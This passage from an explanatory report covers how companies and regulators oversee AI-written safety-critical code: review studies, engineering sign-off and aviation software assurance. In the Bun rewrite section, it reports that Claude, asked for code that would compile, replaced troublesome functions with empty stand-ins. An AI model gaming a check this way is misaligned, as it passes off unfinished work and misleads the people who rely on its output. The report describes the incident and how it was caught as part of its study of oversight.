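These rates depend heavily on what counts as a review. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of the agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented less, as one would expect if a run of good changes makes people less attentive.

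### Half a million lines in 11 days

Nobody can realistically read all of a very large change. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source.

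Kemerer and Paulk studied programmers' review records in 2009 and recommended reading no more than 200 lines of code an hour, a pace at which reviewers found more than half of the faults. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read the old version's 535,496 lines. The new version was longer, and the final change added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read at the same pace. At its fastest, the AI wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output would take more than three hours to read.

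Sumner relied mostly on tests. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks, and it did not depend on the program's language, so the same tests could run on the new version. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he spent much of his time watching the process and correcting it. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude began to replace the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. Before accepting the translation, he also checked that the tests were really running.

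People later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team fixed them all. In one case, a line that added a file to a list was inside a check that the new language strips out of the released version. The line looked almost the same in both languages and worked in the developers' own builds, so even an attentive person comparing the two versions would probably have missed the fault.

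The nineteen faults are only the ones people noticed, so they do not give a miss rate. The pump company could copy this approach for a rewrite that should leave the pump's behaviour unchanged, if its old tests are thorough. A new feature has no old version to compare it with. The project manager also could not have supervised the process as Sumner did, because Sumner knew the original code.

### Labels on AI-written code

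Labeling code as AI-written is a simple way to try to make reviewers more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of these labels with an eye tracker. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short files and told them that some passages came from an AI tool. In fact, people had written all of the code. Each passage was labeled as AI-written for some participants but not for others, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label.

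Participants looked at labelled code for longer, except where it was very short. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complex one. Many said they had been more thorough, but the length of their eye movements, which shows how closely someone reads, did not change. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

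Labels may also lose their effect as they become common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end, and a label on nearly everything doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look.

The label in the experiment also showed the request that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants went back and forth between the request and the code to see whether they matched. The pump manager can do part of this check without reading any code. If she asked for a clearer battery display and the agent's list of changed files includes the alarm code, she can ask why it was changed.

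### Changing how reviewers work

The studies of wrong AI advice give some reason to have reviewers write down what they expect before they see the AI's answer. This also gives them something to do on every change, even a correct one, but nobody has shown that it keeps people alert when only one change in 200 is bad.

An independent opinion can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct warning. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms first and a person read them second. The human readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of these, the AI had marked the cancer and the person dismissed the mark. In the other 32, both missed it. The company could therefore require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses an AI critic's objection to a change.

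Making people slow down does not seem to be enough to overcome the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a delay before people could answer and live feedback showing which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Asking a different question can help people find rare targets. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether there was a target, and they no longer missed targets more often when targets were rare. In another, people picked an item and then decided whether it was a target, and the effect came back in that second decision.

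The pump company could use the first step and replace the second with a test. Each reviewer would have to name the part of a change most likely to hurt a patient, even if it looked fine, and someone would then try that part on the pump. Reviewers would have to think about each change before approving it, and the result would not depend on a judgement that people get wrong when faults are rare. This proposal extrapolates from searches for simple shapes, so the company should check whether it works.

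### Limits on load

The case for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. At the company with the doubling target, the number of careful reviews did not rise with the number of changes, so a limit there would at least have made the shortage visible. If the pump company's programmer has five hours a week for review and reads 400 lines an hour, he can review 2,000 lines a week. Anything beyond that should wait, or the company should decide openly that nobody will read it.

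A company can also save time by turning away work that is not ready. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who were generally willing to review AI-written changes if the changes had a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. These are stated preferences, and the study did not measure whether reviewers find more faults under such rules. But even a non-expert can see whether a change meets most of these conditions.

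Letting an AI critic choose what people read makes bad changes more common in what it flags and rarer in what it passes. In the earlier example, about 1 in 29 of the flagged changes was bad, which is common enough to help reviewers stay alert. The 1,794 changes it passed contained the other 3 bad ones, or about 1 in 600, a third of the rate before the critic sorted them. For those changes, extra automatic tests would probably be a better use of the company's time than human review, because tests don't become less reliable when the work is monotonous.

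### Planted faults

The most promising remedy is to make faults less rare by planting some. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like an L, with a T in 10% of the displays. One version of the task included 50 extra trials in which students were told after each answer whether there had been a T. In that version, they found more of the Ts in the regular trials, where they got no feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. It made no significant difference whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered through the task.

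In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. The more often a letter appeared there, the better the students were at finding it in the real trials. A company that plants only wrong numbers may therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong numbers but no better at noticing a missing alarm. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from believing that targets were more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it. It might therefore help to tell reviewers that faults have been planted, but not where.

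Many countries already require airport X-ray systems that project a fake gun or explosive into the image of a real bag and tell the screener straight away if they have spotted it. The main purpose is to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Planting test cases does not always improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also raised false alarms. For the pump, better detection is worth some extra false alarms.

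If the pump company plants one fault a week among ten real changes, its reviewers will meet a fault about once in every 11 changes instead of once in 200. The company must make sure no planted fault can reach a patient. In the mammography study, the researchers gave the planted cases fictitious names and blocked them from any official report. The company would likewise need its release system to reject planted changes automatically, even if every reviewer approves them.

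Planting faults also lets the company measure how well review works in everyday conditions. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. At one planted fault a week, that estimate takes 20 weeks. With 60 caught out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. If the agent makes ten real changes a week and one in 200 is bad, it produces about 2.6 bad changes a year, and a reviewer with a 60% detection rate lets about one of them through. Given the interval from 20 faults, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 a year. These estimates hold only if the planted faults resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty, which is hard to check because the company knows only about the real faults that somebody has already caught.

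## Sign-off by licensed and senior engineers

After testing and review, somebody has to sign off on the new pump code. The most detailed rules about what such a signature means come from professional engineering. In the United States, states license engineers to offer certain services to the public, such as designing bridges and water systems, and licensed engineers sign and seal the finished plans. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, the seal means that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document, judged by the standards of practice at the time.

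The seal certifies that a competent person directed or checked the work closely enough to take responsibility for it, not that the design is free of faults. Few software engineers hold such a licence, so the pump company would probably have to adopt this standard by choice.

### Responsible charge

An engineer may seal only work that he or she had "responsible charge" of. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work, a definition taken from the model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards. State definitions differ. The Alabama Administrative Code's *330-X-2* adds legal responsibility for the work. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6703* requires independent control and direction, using the engineer's own skill and judgement, and excludes financial liability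 from the meaning of the phrase.

*Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024), written by the state board's lawyer, explains North Carolina's four conditions for being in responsible charge of engineering work. The engineer must have and use the authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and at the end. She must also personally know its scope, limits and special requirements, be able to answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility for the work. If anyone doubts that she was in charge, she has to prove it from her records.

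The same conditions apply to work that the signer did not produce. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *21 NCAC 56 .0701* (2023) covers engineers who delegate tasks, take over from a colleague who can't finish, or adopt a plan sealed in another state. According to ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*, someone who just revises an earlier design can certify only the revisions but must clearly identify them. Utah's rule, as reproduced by CounselStack, is more lenient and lets an engineer seal certain work by others after a thorough review and any necessary corrections.

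NSPE's *Responsible Charge* sets the strictest standard, requiring the engineer to be active from conception to completion. Reviewing documents afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not count. By this standard, a senior programmer who first sees the pump code after the agent has finished it is not in responsible charge, however carefully he reads it. He would have to set the requirements, decide what happens to an interrupted dose, and be able to redirect the agent while it works. Certifying only the agent's revisions would be less work, but he would need to know everything the agent had changed.

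### An ethics opinion on AI-drafted work

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these duties to AI in Case 24-2, published as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to give a client a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The supervisor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A had AI software draft both documents, using a drafting tool that was new to the market and that Engineer A had never tried.

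Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, and sealed it as a draft. Engineer A gave the plans a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The client also found that the plans had dimensions that did not line up and lacked key safety features, including some that local regulations required.

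The board did not object to the use of AI as such. It decided that Engineer A's thorough check had kept the report under his or her direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But it faulted Engineer A for putting the client's private information into an open AI interface without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It judged the plans more harshly, finding that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

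The opinion is less clear about disclosure. The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. But it had argued earlier that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure, under the rule that engineers credit others' work. The board's approval of the report is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's rule that later review is not enough. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and gathered the material for the report, which may explain the difference.

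The case is a warning for companies that rely on the signer's qualifications. The board considered Engineer A competent, with strong technical expertise, yet the plans already carried a seal when the client found the omissions. The board contrasted this with an older case in which an engineer with no experience in facilities design or construction began offering both services after buying a CD-ROM advertised as making design as easy as pointing and clicking. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A had the knowledge to check the work but did not use it.

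### What licensing bodies say about AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other. Engineers may use it if they are already competent in the field and review the output. NCEES adopted a similar position in 2025, adding that engineers must independently check AI results before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed the NCEES statement on to licensees and noted that it was not yet law in Idaho.

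North Carolina went further. The state board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program, and to keep records of her input data, her methods, and how she validated the results. This would restore something like Spinellis's control gate, since the signer would again have to understand the work well enough to do it. The pump company could test this by picking one routine at random and asking the signer to write it unaided.

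Chantell Cornett, who represents the public on Arizona's licensing board, wrote about AI in the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*. She suggests that investigators handling a complaint should ask more than whether the engineer used AI. They should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. She also advises firms to start with scheduling, summaries and similar tasks before using AI for anything that needs a seal. These are her own views, not NCEES policy. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, likewise holds that the licensed engineer remains responsible however a project uses AI.

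These positions concern AI that helps make a design. NSPE also wants engineering licensure standards to apply to the people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety, such as a pump that adjusts doses with a trained model.

### What a reviewer who knows the code notices

A small electrical project shows what competence adds to a review. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, a 2026 case study by Gass, describes a designer who asked an AI tool to suggest wires and circuit breakers for two heat pumps in a house. A breaker cuts the power before too much current can overheat the wire. The label on the larger outdoor unit required wiring rated for at least 22 amps and a breaker of no more than 30 amps.

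The AI's first suggestions looked like ordinary household practice, but the designer found several problems by comparing them with the label, the site and the US National Electrical Code:

- For the larger unit, the AI paired a 25-amp breaker with a wire that the designer considered good for only 20 amps, so the wire could overload without tripping the breaker.
- It sometimes suggested single-pole breakers. The units run on 240 volts from two live wires, and a single-pole breaker disconnects only one of them.
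- It chose a common indoor cable, although the outdoor equipment needed wiring rated for wet locations.

The designer had to allow for each outdoor unit also powering an indoor unit. The final design used thicker wire with a wet-location rating, and two-pole breakers of 25 and 30 amps. The thinner wire would technically have been enough for the smaller unit, but the designer used the thicker wire for both to avoid confusing a later inspector.

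The AI accepted the corrections only after the designer named the missing rule or condition. The pump manager could have compared a breaker's rating with the maximum on the label, a small check with a definite answer, but she probably would not have thought to ask whether the cable could get wet. The designer's knowledge mattered here mainly because it suggested which questions to ask.

The paper covers only one installation, and its text and table give different breakers as the AI's first suggestion for the smaller unit. The designer may also have misread the code in one place. The table applies a 125% margin to the minimum current on the label, but manufacturers normally include such a margin in that figure already. Counting it twice leads to thicker wire than necessary, which is safe but costs more. A reviewer who misread a rule in the other direction could approve something dangerous,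 so even a competent signer should record their reasons for someone else to check.

### Amazon's approval rule

Companies can require a similar signature for ordinary software. In March 2026, Amazon reportedly began requiring a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change by a junior or mid-level engineer. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, notes that Amazon already had standard code reviews, so the change was to add an approval specifically for work done with AI.

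The rule followed a series of outages. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote to staff that the availability of the site and its infrastructure had "not been good recently". An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the system. It linked the incidents to AI-assisted changes, and the causes it listed included new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards. The Decoder also mentions reports that Amazon's AI coding tools may have contributed to two outages at AWS, its cloud business.

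Amazon disputed much of this. Its spokesperson Maxine Tagay told IT Brew, for *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code, and that AWS was not involved. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an engineer who follows an AI's bad advice and types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. But one incident doesn't establish a trend, and neither article gives enough detail to resolve the disagreement.

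If the spokesperson is right, a senior engineer who read only AI-written code would have prevented none of these outages. The reported rule covers all AI-assisted changes, so it might have applied to one of them. Neither article gives figures on whether the approvals reduced outages. To find out, Amazon would have to compare outages per thousand changes before and after the rule. It would need to count changes made with and without AI separately, because other repairs made at the same time could also improve reliability.

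As reported, the rule also requires less of the signer than responsible charge does, because a senior engineer can approve a change without having set its requirements or followed the work.

### What a signature adds

The case for sign-off depends partly on the signer's competence. Texas, North Carolina and NCEES all tell engineers not to use AI to work outside their field, a rule that would stop the pump manager from signing for code she can't judge. Seniority alone is a poor substitute, since years of experience did not predict which programmers would spot wrong assertions. The company should choose signers by how well they know the particular work and how well they catch planted faults.

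Requiring a signature can also give someone a reason to refuse. An engineer under pressure to release a design can tell her employer that the law forbids her to seal it. The employer can't simply hand the design to a colleague, who would have to meet the same conditions. At the pump company, a programmer normally has to explain only a rejection. If he had to sign for each approval and record his reasons, he would have to justify approvals too.

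But a signature does not give the signer more time or information. If senior engineers have to approve a whole team's AI-assisted changes on top of their other work, they may simply approve more of them without comment, as reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Requiring a signature would then mainly determine in advance who gets blamed. The blame also comes late, because a licensing board usually investigates after someone complains, and a rarely triggered fault can stay hidden for years.

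Responsible charge partly addresses this objection. Tripp recommends a ten-question test by Stacey Smith, a former member of the North Carolina board. Its questions include whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand the details, and whether she knows the capabilities and methods of the people who did it. An engineer who has to answer no has grounds to withhold her seal, but her employer still has to provide the time. For an AI agent, the question about capabilities and methods is hard to answer without a record of the current model's past faults.

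Close involvement can also make a reviewer less likely to question the design. If the senior programmer decided that an interrupted dose should restart from the beginning, he will probably approve code that does that. He understands the design better than an outsider would, but he shares the assumptions behind it. Aircraft makers therefore have someone other than the author verify the most critical work. The pump company needs such a check in addition to the signature.

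The company can design the sign-off to provide some of the missing time and information. Signers could record which version they examined, how long they spent, which checks they repeated and what they did not look at. They should be able to refuse to sign because they had too little time, even if they found no fault. Until they sign, the code could carry a warning like the one in the Oklahoma Administrative Code's *245:15-17-2*, which allows unsealed preliminary drawings if they state in large bold letters that they are not for construction.

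New Jersey requires each professional who contributes to a document to sign for their own part. The pump company could do the same, with the programmer signing for the code and a pharmacist for the dose limits and the handling of interrupted doses. The manager would sign only for what she can confirm herself, for example that both of them examined the same version and that this version is going into the pumps.

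## What aviation requires before a design is accepted

Aircraft makers must show an outside authority how they checked a design, and for the most critical parts, someone other than the author must do the checking. Suppose an AI agent has written the software that raises an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that destroy lift after touchdown and press the wheels onto the runway. If the software raised them in flight, the aircraft could crash. As with the pump, the finished software contains no AI, so engineers can read and test it.

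The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes the usual route to approval for airborne software. It recognises DO-178C, in which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE list what developers should achieve and what evidence they should keep. A company may propose another method, but must show EASA that it is equally safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also recognises DO-178C.

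### Software levels

Safety engineers first work out the worst thing a failure could do to the aircraft. The severity sets the software's level, from A to E, and the developer must meet every objective for that level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition within each decision |
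| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 69 | 18 | Each decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The spoiler software would probably be level A. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more that require independence, so the main difference for more dangerous software is who does the checking. At level C, only quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its own plans, must be independent, and a programmer may review and test her own code. At level A, somebody else must confirm that the code meets the requirements and that the tests are correct.

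DO-178C dates from 2011 and does not settle who the author is when an AI agent writes the code. The cautious reading is to treat the engineer who directed the agent as the author and have another person verify the result.

The levels do not correspond to measured failure rates. An aircraft maker has to keep catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so level A requires evidence about how people developed and checked the software.

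### From requirement to code to test

The company first explains to EASA, in a plan, how it intends to meet the objectives, and at the end it writes a summary of what it did. EASA can ask for any of the records produced in between.

Those records must connect each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the spoilers, the chain might run like this:

1. The aircraft's designers require the spoilers to rise after landing, but never in flight.
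2. A high-level software requirement says that the spoilers rise when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground.
3. Low-level requirements say how the software knows that it is on the ground: the wheels are spinning or a sensor detects weight on them.
4. Particular lines of code implement each low-level requirement.
5. Testers derive test cases and expected results from the requirements, then record what the software did.

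Engineers must be able to trace requirements down to the code, to find any that nobody implemented, and trace code back up to the requirements, to find any code that no requirement calls for.

The upward direction is especially useful with an AI agent because it can bring the agent's unconfirmed assumptions to someone who can judge them. Suppose the agent adds a two-second delay so that a bounce on landing does not raise the spoilers. The delay might be a good idea, but it also lengthens the landing. The reviewer finds no requirement behind it, so the team must either remove it or record it as a "derived requirement" and send it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

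Complete records can still be worthless. If the agent writes the code first and then writes requirements to match, the two-second delay will have a requirement too. Someone who knows how aircraft land therefore has to write the requirements, or at least examine them, before any code exists.

In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, language models wrote tests that found more faults when the models had not seen the code. This fits the practice of deriving tests from requirements, though that practice does not help if the requirement itself is wrong.

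### Structural coverage and a worked example

After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, usually the testers missed a case, the requirements left something out, or the code should not be there. Adding a test just to make the code run would hide the last two problems.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a drone's software, some of it automatically generated. The developers measured coverage against level B and had to repeat their tests to close the gaps.

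For level A, developers' tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a yes-or-no choice in the program, and a condition is one of the facts it depends on. The tests must make every decision and condition come out both ways, and must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. They must also use every entry and exit point in the program's routines.

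The spoiler decision has three conditions:

armed AND (wheels spinning OR weight on wheels)

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the weight. The result changes in each pair. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. Ten conditions may need only 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

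The weaker kinds of coverage need fewer tests but catch fewer mistakes. Test 1 alone runs the instruction that raises the spoilers, which satisfies level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies level B. Both tests would still pass if the agent had written "no weight on wheels" by mistake. Test 3 would catch the mistake, because the faulty program would raise the spoilers when the wheels are still and have no weight on them, as in flight.

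MC/DC also has gaps. Suppose the agent puts the brackets in the wrong place:

(armed AND wheels spinning) OR weight on wheels

This version raises the spoilers whenever the sensor detects weight, even if the pilot has not armed them. It passes all four tests, and the coverage tool still reports full MC/DC. The two versions behave differently only when the spoilers are not armed and the sensor detects weight, and none of the four tests covers that case. Replacing test 2 with "not armed, wheels still, weight on wheels" would also satisfy MC/DC for the correct code and would catch the fault.

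Testers can reach 100% coverage with different choices of test cases. If a requirement says that the spoilers must never rise unless the pilot has armed them, a good tester will try to make them rise when the pilot hasn't armed them, to find the fault. The reviewer should look at which cases the testers chose before looking at the percentage.

Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the agent left out the weight sensor, the first three tests would still give full MC/DC of the remaining code. Only test 4, which comes from the requirement, would fail.

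### Verify the output or qualify the tool

Aircraft developers used software tools long before language models, and they have two ways to deal with a tool that might be wrong. They can verify its output as if a person had produced it, or they can qualify the tool, which means gathering formal evidence that it is reliable enough for them to skip or reduce those checks. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) states that a team must qualify a tool under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, if it wants to rely on the tool's output without full manual verification.

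EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If nobody does, and safety-related work depends on the output, the company should qualify the tool, more strictly where the risk is greater.

Tool qualification has five levels, and a tool that can insert a fault must meet a higher standard than one that can only overlook a fault. A tool that writes level A code needs TQL-1, the strictest level, unless the team fully checks its output. A tool that only checks level A code needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on how many other checks the team drops because of it.

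TQL-1 is about as demanding as level A. Developers of a conventional code generator can meet it because the generator follows fixed translation rules that they can write down, trace and test one by one. A language model lacks most of what its developers would need to meet TQL-1.

Qualification begins with a statement of what the tool should do. An engineer can test a requirement like "translate this diagram into these instructions", but not "write correct code for any request in English", because nobody can list all the requests or say in advance what the right answer to each would be. A language model's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers set in training, and an engineer can't trace a requirement to particular numbers the way she could trace it to lines of code.

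The tool must also stay the same. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for violations of formal properties, lists what DO-330 requires even of a tool that only checks code. ESBMC's developers would need operational requirements that state where the tool's coverage ends, a plan to verify the tool, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls that keep users on the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do may have to be qualified again. An AI supplier that replaces its models every few months would find this much harder, especially if the customer reaches the model over the internet and doesn't control the version.

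An agent's good record is a poor substitute for checking its code. Suppose the agent has written 1,000 routines and careful checking found no fault in any of them. By the 3/*p* rule, the company could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the agent's routines are faulty. That would be impressive for a programmer, but it doesn't justify an end to checking level A code. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, also notes that such guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration of the generator and for the kind of work the sample represents.

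A company can still use an unqualified agent and accept its code on the same terms as a programmer's, as long as the company does all the checking.

### What full verification asks of people

For the spoiler software, full verification means that people other than the engineer who directed the agent:

- compare the software's requirements with what the aircraft needs
- read the design and code against the requirements
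- check that the test cases would expose a fault and that the expected results are right
- explain every failed test and every gap in coverage

They must also check the code against the project's coding standards. DO-178C calls for developers to define and follow these standards (*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, 2025). Standards such as MISRA C++ forbid risky ways of writing a program, and software can do most of the checking.

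A reviewer needs 100 hours to read 20,000 lines of code at the pace Kemerer and Paulk recommended, not counting time spent on the tests. An agent makes coding cheaper, but coding is only part of the cost of level A software, and a company gains little from faster coding if its reviewers are already busy.

Rewrites make this problem worse. EASA asks for a change impact analysis when software it has already approved is changed. In this analysis, engineers identify what changed, what the change could affect and what they must verify again. The analysis also covers new versions of the tools. This is another reason to keep the agent's changes small.

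Checking a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool makes sense only if the checks would catch a fault no matter who or what introduced it. The experiments with programmers and radiologists suggest that people miss many machine errors, particularly when the machine is usually right. Tan similarly argues that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct. Aviation's checks have a good record with code from people and conventional tools, but that record doesn't measure how well the checks work on code from language models.

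Companies can rely less on human reviewers by using conventional tools for checks that have a definite answer. They can qualify these tools at a lower level than the agent would need, because the tools write no code. A formal proof can also replace some tests and reviews, but people still have to decide whether it proves the right thing. EASA recommends considering runtime protection as well, such as a guard against counters wrapping around, because analysis alone may not be enough for levels A and B.

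Tan tried such a mixture on a different kind of design, part of a wing's internal structure. He divided the analysis into 17 units of work and decided in advance what evidence he would accept for each. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and this passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software calculated the stresses. They were low enough, but the evidence did not meet his standard for showing that they would stay much the same if the part were divided into smaller elements. He therefore did not count the result as a pass and referred it to engineering judgement.

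The author ran this single case himself, and he does not claim that the structure is safe or that the method saves time. The case is useful because he fixed the required evidence before anyone saw the number, so a favourable number alone was not enough for acceptance. A non-expert could enforce that rule, but an expert would have to set the evidence standard.

In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) analysed the use of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They concluded that the models can help substantially but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards. They also warned that engineers may reject useful output for no good reason.

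### Who may approve the work

In Europe, most makers of large aircraft hold a design organisation approval under Part 21 of the EU's aviation rules. Point 21.A.239 requires approval holders to have an independent function that verifies their demonstrations of compliance, the documents meant to show that a design meets the rules.

Compliance verification engineers do this work. According to EASA's guidance, they must not have created the compliance data they verify, though they may work with the people who did. They sign the documents to show their agreement. The company selects them for their knowledge, background and experience, and defines what each may sign for. An engineer authorized only for structures can't sign for the spoiler software, however senior she is.

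Aviation's requirement for independent verification differs from the rule for licensed engineers in the United States, who may seal only work that they directed or closely supervised. A licensed engineer's signature shows that the signer understood how the work was done. AI-written software needs that and also a verification engineer's signature, which shows that someone other than the developer reviewed the work, and one person cannot easily provide both.

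In the United States, the FAA can delegate approvals to people outside the agency. A designated engineering representative may approve technical data, or recommend its approval, within limits the FAA sets. Applicants for the role must show suitable education, experience and knowledge of the regulations in their field. Large manufacturers such as Boeing usually hold an organisation designation authorisation, which lets their own employees make some of the findings that FAA staff would otherwise make.

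Neither system gives a non-expert supervisor the role of approving the software. A project manager can decide when to release it to the next stage, but someone with recognised competence in that field gives the technical approval.

The main weakness of delegation is that the delegates usually work for the company whose design they assess. They know the product better than a regulator could, but are also aware of what a delay would cost their employer. Independence in DO-178C only means that the author doesn't verify her own work, so her reviewer may have the same manager, deadline and assumptions.

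### The new rules on AI

European regulators and industry committees are writing rules for AI in aviation, but these mostly cover trained models used in the aircraft or in operations, such as a system that helps pilots compare airports when they have to divert. The rules add little about AI that writes ordinary software.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. It proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents these as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers two of EASA's AI levels, which are separate from the software levels A to E. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it cooperates with people and may make decisions or act automatically under human oversight.

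In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and that systems could not continue to learn in operation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation blog, reports that EASA's draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools without independent human checks. If the blog is right, the proposal addresses AI in engineering only to rule out using an AI to check safety-related work when nobody checks the AI.

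AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March and that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. The draft extends that guidance to more advanced automation and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

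ED-324, which the American standards body SAE will publish as ARP6983, is meant to give developers of machine-learning systems something like what DO-178C gives developers of ordinary software. EUROCAE lists it as "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date, but the standard was still a draft at the start of October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year.

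| Document | Status in early October 2026 | AI in the aircraft or in operations | AI as a design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Published in 2011 | No special method for trained models | Yes, on the same terms as any other tool |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses to comments | Yes, for assistance and cooperation with people | Not its main subject |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, planned for the end of 2026 | Yes | No |

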